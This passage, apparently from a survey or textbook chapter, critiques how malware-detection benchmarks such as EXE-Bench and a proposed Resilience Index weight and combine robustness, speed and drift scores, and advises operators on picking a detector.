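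| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, FDRS | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| BBDnn, RsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The EMBER decision trees rank first, and Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-made features are still worth using for Windows malware. The result supports this for the one feature-based model they tested, but it is little evidence about feature-based models in general. The ranking also leaves out adversarially trained detectors, the most common kind of defence, because training them would have taken too long.

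### What the robustness score measures

The team tested the ordinary models against direct attacks and on files altered to evade other models. It tested the certified models only on such files, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the certified models, but point out that none of them reached the top of the ranking. That is a good answer for models like BBDnn, which scored 0.79 for robustness while its FDRS version scored only 0.58 despite having the easier test. It doesn't explain cases where the certified model does better. AvastStyleConv, another raw-byte network, scored 0.01 and its FDRS version 0.19, a difference that may come from the certified design or from the easier test.

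BBDnn's score has a similar problem. BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and GAMMA often adds its bytes after that point. An attacker who knew this would put them earlier.

R also depends on the choice of B. Some attacks add a few megabytes, so most of the area comes from very large changes. If B were two megabytes, a detector that withstood every change of up to 4,096 bytes and failed beyond that would have an R of 0.002. Adding an attack with larger changes would raise B and could alter the scores of all the models already tested.

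### How much the order depends on the weights

Averaging the scores with equal weight lets a good score on one measure make up for a bad score on another. MalConv ranks well above the RsDel version of BBDnn because it is fast, although its robustness score is 0.18 and the RsDel version's is 0.61. When Ponte and colleagues removed the speed score, the RsDel version rose from 22nd place to 4th.

The speed formula also contains a hidden weight, because it measures time in seconds. An I of 0.05 corresponds to about three seconds per file. If the formula used minutes, the same model would have an I of 0.95 and again come fourth. The team also tried 1/(1 + t) and found no meaningful change, but that formula uses seconds too.

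First place is also sensitive to the weights. The decision trees lead BBDnn by less than 0.01, and BBDnn would win if speed counted for more than about 30% instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally. Variation between training runs might also change the winner, but the leaderboard gives no margins of error to check this.

The published table is also confusing because it is sorted by each model's average rank on the four measures rather than by S. The RsDel version of BBDnn is eighth in that table.

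In defence of the combined score, Ponte and colleagues argue that the four rankings agree well enough to justify it. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings do not agree at all and 1 when they are identical, was 0.48 (p = 0.0021). For four rankings, the average rank correlation between pairs is

(4W − 1) / 3 = (4 × 0.48 − 1) / 3 = 0.31

The low p-value makes it unlikely that the four rankings are unrelated, but with a correlation of 0.31 they still disagree considerably, so the combined ranking depends on the weights. Agreement is also an odd reason to average them, because if they agreed perfectly, any one of them would be enough and the weights would not matter.

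The team also removed each measure in turn to test how stable the ranking was. They report a rank correlation of 0.56 for the temporal score and say that removing this score moved no model by more than six places. With 30 models, shifts that small imply a correlation of at least 0.76 between the old and new rankings, so the 0.56 probably compares the temporal score with the other three measures and does not directly measure the ranking's stability.

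A stronger argument for EXE-Bench is that it publishes all four scores and has an interactive dashboard where users can replace the equal weighting with their own.

### The Resilience Index

Choosing unequal weights requires a reason for each of them. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, combine three quantities into a Resilience Index from 0 to 100:

RI = 100 × [0.4 × A′/A + 0.4 × (1 − ASR) + 0.2 × (D + 100)/200]

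A is the detector's accuracy without an attack, and A′ is its accuracy under attack. D is the change in the detection rate of a second detector, which looks for unusual inputs. The study planned feature-space attacks on a neural network and tested them on a random forest, using 30 features of files from EMBER.

Alevcan and colleagues give accuracy and resistance to attack a weight of 0.4 each because they consider these the main aims of detection, and give the second detector 0.2 as an extra. They add that these weights fit the priorities of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. But a list of priorities can at most rank the terms, so it doesn't justify choosing a weight of 0.4 over 0.3 or 0.6.

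The weighted score also counts one measurement twice. The study's ASR is the share of all attacked inputs that the detector gets wrong, so 1 − ASR equals A′, the accuracy on those inputs. Under the single-step attack FGSM, for example, the ASR was 52.9% and the accuracy 47.1%. Together, the two terms carry four-fifths of the weight.

Dividing by A creates another problem, because it rewards a detector for low accuracy without an attack. The random forest's accuracy was 88.2% without an attack and 47.1% under FGSM. A detector that fell from 60% to the same 47.1% would score ten points higher, although it is never more accurate and is much less accurate on ordinary files.

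The printed results do not match the formula either. The study's own inputs give an index of about 46.9 under FGSM and 54.7 under the multi-step attack PGD, but the paper prints 54.99 and 49.76, which reverses the order. The formula's order makes more sense, because the random forest was more accurate under PGD (56.3%) than under FGSM. Readers could not have noticed this discrepancy from the index alone, which is a good reason to publish the components of any combined score.

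Some weights do have a clear meaning. In the overall TPR described earlier, for example, the weight on the TPR under attack is the share of malware that attackers disguise. But speed and detection have no common scale unless the operator assigns a monetary value to both.

### Poisoning and intrusion detection

The ELSA competition and EXE-Bench cover evasion and drift. All their detectors train on data that the organisers assume to be clean, so a high rank is no evidence that a detector would resist poisoning.

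A benchmark for poisoning would have to rank training methods, because the attack happens before the detector is finished. The organisers could run each method on clean and poisoned versions of the same training set and compare the results as described earlier. Abad and colleagues compare backdoor defences partly in this way, but on image classifiers. The organisers would also need to keep the trigger secret, since entrants who knew it could delete every file that contains it.

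A benchmark for network intrusion detectors would need recordings from several networks. It would also have to specify the unit in which it counts false alarms and define a detection, since that definition greatly affected ThreaTrace's precision. Any altered traffic would have to follow the network's protocols and still carry out the attack.

### Choosing a detector from a leaderboard

Operators can often avoid weights by setting minimum requirements. For example, a company might require a robustness score of at least 0.50 and a verdict within half a second on an ordinary laptop, which corresponds to an I of 0.61 in EXE-Bench. Five of the 30 models meet both requirements: the EMBER decision trees, BBDnn and three of BBDnn's certified versions. The decision trees have the highest T and R of all the models and tie for the highest P. Based on these scores, a company has reason to choose another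 model only if it needs a verdict in less than about 0.14 seconds, the average time the decision trees take.

The company should then check whether the benchmark's conditions match its own:

- EXE-Bench allows an FPR of 1%. If the company can accept only 0.1%, it needs the TPR at that level, and the order may be different.
- T covers more than three years without retraining. A company that updates its detector every month should give more weight to the first few months after training.
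- R covers black-box attacks, most of them with large changes. If the company's mail server rejects files above a certain size, it needs the detection rates for smaller budgets.

The detector's place in a larger product also matters. Ponte and colleagues' study of multi-stage products describes signature checks that take hundredths of a second, static models that take fractions of a second, and sandboxes that often need several seconds. If many files go on to a sandbox anyway, saving a tenth of a second in the static model makes little difference. An attack can also slow the whole product without evading it, by lowering the static model's confidence so that more files go to the sandbox. A ranking of single models cannot show this. Commercial antivirus tests cover whole products, but Ponte and colleagues point out that these tests report detection rates and false alarms and leave out robustness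 and use of computing resources.

For an Android app store, the choice between DeepTrust and DREBIN depends on how much trouble false alarms cause and which attackers are likely. If the store receives 10,000 harmless apps a day and the measured FPRs hold, DeepTrust raises about 98 false alarms a day and DREBIN 36, but DeepTrust catches far more altered malware in both attack tracks. Before accepting the extra alarms, the store should compare the detectors at the same FPR on its own apps and test DeepTrust against an attack on both of its networks at once.
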